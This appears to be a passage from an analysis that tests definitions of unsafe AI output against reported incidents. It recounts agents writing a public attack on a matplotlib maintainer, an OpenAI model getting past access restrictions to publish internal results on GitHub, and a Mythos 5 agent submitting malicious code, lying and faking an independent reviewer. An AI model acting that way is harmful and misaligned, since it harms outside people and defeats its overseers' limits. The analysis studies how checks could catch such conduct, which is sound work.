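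Past incidents can supply cases that nobody would have invented. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the replay is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour.

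### Verdicts on the three messages

The table applies the definitions from earlier sections to messages A, B and C. Suppose the answer key permits sending A to the contractor but not to a stranger, and forbids posting B on an open website. It permits posting C to five colleagues but not to thousands of people who are already sending the maintainer abuse. Some people would reject this last prohibition because it lets a hostile audience determine what a critic may publish.

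| Definition | A: the password | B: the summary on an open website | C: the attack on the maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and audience | Safe to the contractor, who is on the label; unsafe to a stranger | Unsafe, because the summary inherits the protocol's list of readers | Safe, because all its sources are public |
| Observer's knowledge, with a minimum number of remaining values | Unsafe to a stranger, because only one value remains; the contractor needs an exception | No verdict, because a protocol has no list of possible values | Safe, because it reveals no secret |
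| Learned barrier on the text | The same for the contractor and a stranger, because the text is the same | Probably unsafe, but also for the people on the list | Unsafe if the wording is hostile; possibly safe if it is polite |
| Worst-case reader | Unsafe to a stranger, who gains the ability to log in | Unsafe, because some reader may gain the missing step | No useful verdict, because readers could already send threats |
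| Ban on making readers more confident of something false | Safe to anybody, because the password is genuine | Safe if the summary is accurate | Safe if every statement is true |
| Limit of 50 hostile messages a day | Does not apply | Does not apply | Safe for five colleagues; unsafe above 5,000 readers if 1% of them write |
| Log-odds test with a threshold of 0.1 | Unsafe to a stranger; safe to the contractor if his access adds little risk | Unsafe, because the forecast adds 1.61 | Unsafe if the post multiplies a rare risk; possibly safe if threats were already common |
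| Causal harm with entitlements | Harmful if a stranger copies records; withholding is harmful if the contractor loses the job | Harmful if a reader misuses it, even if a rival would have published it | Harmful if threats leave the maintainer worse off than his default |
| Limit on the audience | Safe to anybody, because there is one recipient | Unsafe, because the number of readers has no limit | Safe in a closed channel; unsafe on an open site |

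The label check matches the key on A and B, and the log-odds test can come close to matching it on all three if its forecasts are good. Only the causal definition counts withholding the password from the contractor as a harm.

An author could call a message unsafe if any of several definitions marks it, but then the false alarms add up. Three tests that each wrongly flag a different 0.1% of harmless messages would produce about 30,000 false alarms among 10 million messages. Requiring every test to agree would remove almost all of these false alarms, but if one of the tests were the label check, message C would never be flagged. It is probably better to apply different definitions to different messages, such as a label check for anything that draws on a restricted file and a forecast for public posts about named people.

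### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request (a proposed code change) for matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The agent replied in the public thread with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had written it, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The project did require a human to take part in new contributions, and Shambaugh had prepared this task as practice for beginners.

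Anyone could read the post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The technology news site Ars Technica then ran an article about the dispute that attributed quotes to Shambaugh that he had never written. He guesses that the reporters asked a chatbot to fetch quotes from his blog, which blocks AI agents, and that the chatbot invented some. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had produced the quotes.

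Shambaugh doesn't describe the post as revealing any secret, so a label check would not have marked it. A classifier for personal attacks would probably have marked it before publication, but one that sensitive might also mark a fair complaint about the project's policy. A check for false statements would have caught part of it, since Shambaugh found obvious factual errors in the agent's posts. An audience limit would also have marked the post before publication, along with every other post on the blog, where the operator had told the agent to write often about its work.

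The result of the log-odds test depends on the choice of $H$. Suppose a little-known volunteer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of receiving a credible threat in a given month, and the post raises it to 1.2 in 100,000. That adds 0.18 to the log-odds, so a system with a threshold of 0.1 would withhold the post. The test might also have worked if $H$ were "a major news site publishes false statements about the maintainer", but few authors would have thought of that harm. Shambaugh notes that there was little reason to expect the post to go viral, so a forecast based on its likely audience could have been far too low.

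Outsiders don't know for certain who decided to write the post. The operator later came forward anonymously and claimed not to have ordered it or read it before publication. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. 404 Media cautions that people overhype and misrepresent such agents. A definition based on the text and its audience classifies the post the same way in all three cases, so we can apply it without settling who decided to write the post, which a definition based on the system's intentions would require.

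Most of the damage came after publication, so a definition that tracked the post's audience could still have prompted somebody to act. Shambaugh reports that the agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. It apologised during that time but left the attack online. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. The operator says that when the agent reported the negative reactions, they only told it to act more professionally. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own account, which he thinks has limited the damage so far.

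### The training method posted to GitHub

OpenAI's July 2026 report on long-running models describes a model that published its results against instructions. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had found a method that gave a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, getting past restrictions on external access to open a public pull request.

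OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record submissions, one of them written by an AI model, cite the OpenAI model's method. Together they cut the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890. When the company Prime Intellect tested Opus 4.7 on the contest, Opus found the pull request, used the method and credited the source.

The case is clearest under the label check. If the label allowed only people in the Slack channel to read the results, the state became unsafe when the model opened the public pull request, and a check on the upload would have marked it unsafe just before that. But this model found a way around the restrictions, so even the right definition might not have prevented the release. The specification must also define whose instructions set the label. Here OpenAI's should have taken precedence, because the contest's organisers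 had no authority to make OpenAI's results public.

A classifier for harmful text would probably have passed the pull request, since a training method reads like ordinary technical writing. The log-odds test would have passed it too, unless $H$ included the loss of a company's unpublished research. OpenAI doesn't report any harm from the release, and the other entrants benefited from it. The label check's alarm would therefore be false under an answer key based on harm, but true under one based on release. Two authors could measure different false-alarm rates for the same test just because they started their unsafe sets at different links in the chain.

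### False identities in a security test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the July incident behind the transcript search. AISI had set AI agents a security challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs with seven models. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

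In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent sent a pull request containing malicious code to the maintainer of a real open-source project. It had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would help it take over a target in the test, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent also sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer. When a student, Sinan Can Demir, posted a public warning, the agent denied the accusation, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong.

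Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone" (*AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*). But he stood by his warning, and the maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The simplest definition for this test would have been a list of permitted recipients. The agents had no need to contact anybody outside the exercise, so the first message to an outsider would have been unsafe, and a program could have flagged it before it was sent. AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, so the rule would have to distinguish fetching a file from writing to a person. The rule wouldn't depend on what the agent believed. In its recorded reasoning, the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, yet iTnews reports that it apparently took the developers to be part of the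 test.

A ban on false statements would have flagged the denial and the fake review before the agent posted them. Permitted secrets and audience size were irrelevant, because the harm depended on persuading one maintainer. The agent's records showed that it controlled both accounts, so a checker with access to those records could have known that the review wasn't independent without modeling the readers. A text classifier might have flagged Demir's warning and passed the fake review, because the warning accused somebody of spreading malware while the review calmly reported finding no problem. If an assistant had discovered the malware and a text barrier had blocked its warning as an attack on the contributor, the maintainer might have accepted the code.

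Harm that begins with one person can also spread to many. A limit of 500 recipients would have permitted every message the agent sent, but the code could have reached everyone who used the program if the maintainer had accepted it. An audience limit for code therefore has to count the people who would run it as well as those who read the proposal.

The log-odds test would probably have flagged the pull request before the agent sent it, since the agent wrote it to get malicious code into somebody's software. Whether the forecast came true depends on how $H$ is worded. If $H$ is "somebody outside the test runs the malicious code", it came true. According to Willison, the technical report describes a suspicious user who tested the code, and the agent briefly had access to that user's isolated environment while they did so. If $H$ is "an outsider suffers damage", the investigation has found no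 such case. A definition that counts only actual harm would therefore not have flagged the pull request, although AISI considers that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI's own security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. AISI ended the runs and isolated the affected machines within about an hour, but the messages had already reached real people.

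Misbehaviour was also far more common in this exercise than in the 10 million messages, so if a test applied to whole runs caught 99% of bad cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, about 99% of its alarms would be correct. AISI warns against applying its results to ordinary use. Besides the missing filters, some runs had faulty instructions that made the intended solution seem impossible, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

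A leak in a separate Mythos 5 run was closer to message A. The agent publicly posted the login details of a GitHub account it had created, so that agents in other runs could use them. Later agents found and used the account. A label check could easily have missed this leak, because the agent had created the account itself and nobody had labelled its password. A rule that treats all login details as restricted by default would have marked the post before it went out.
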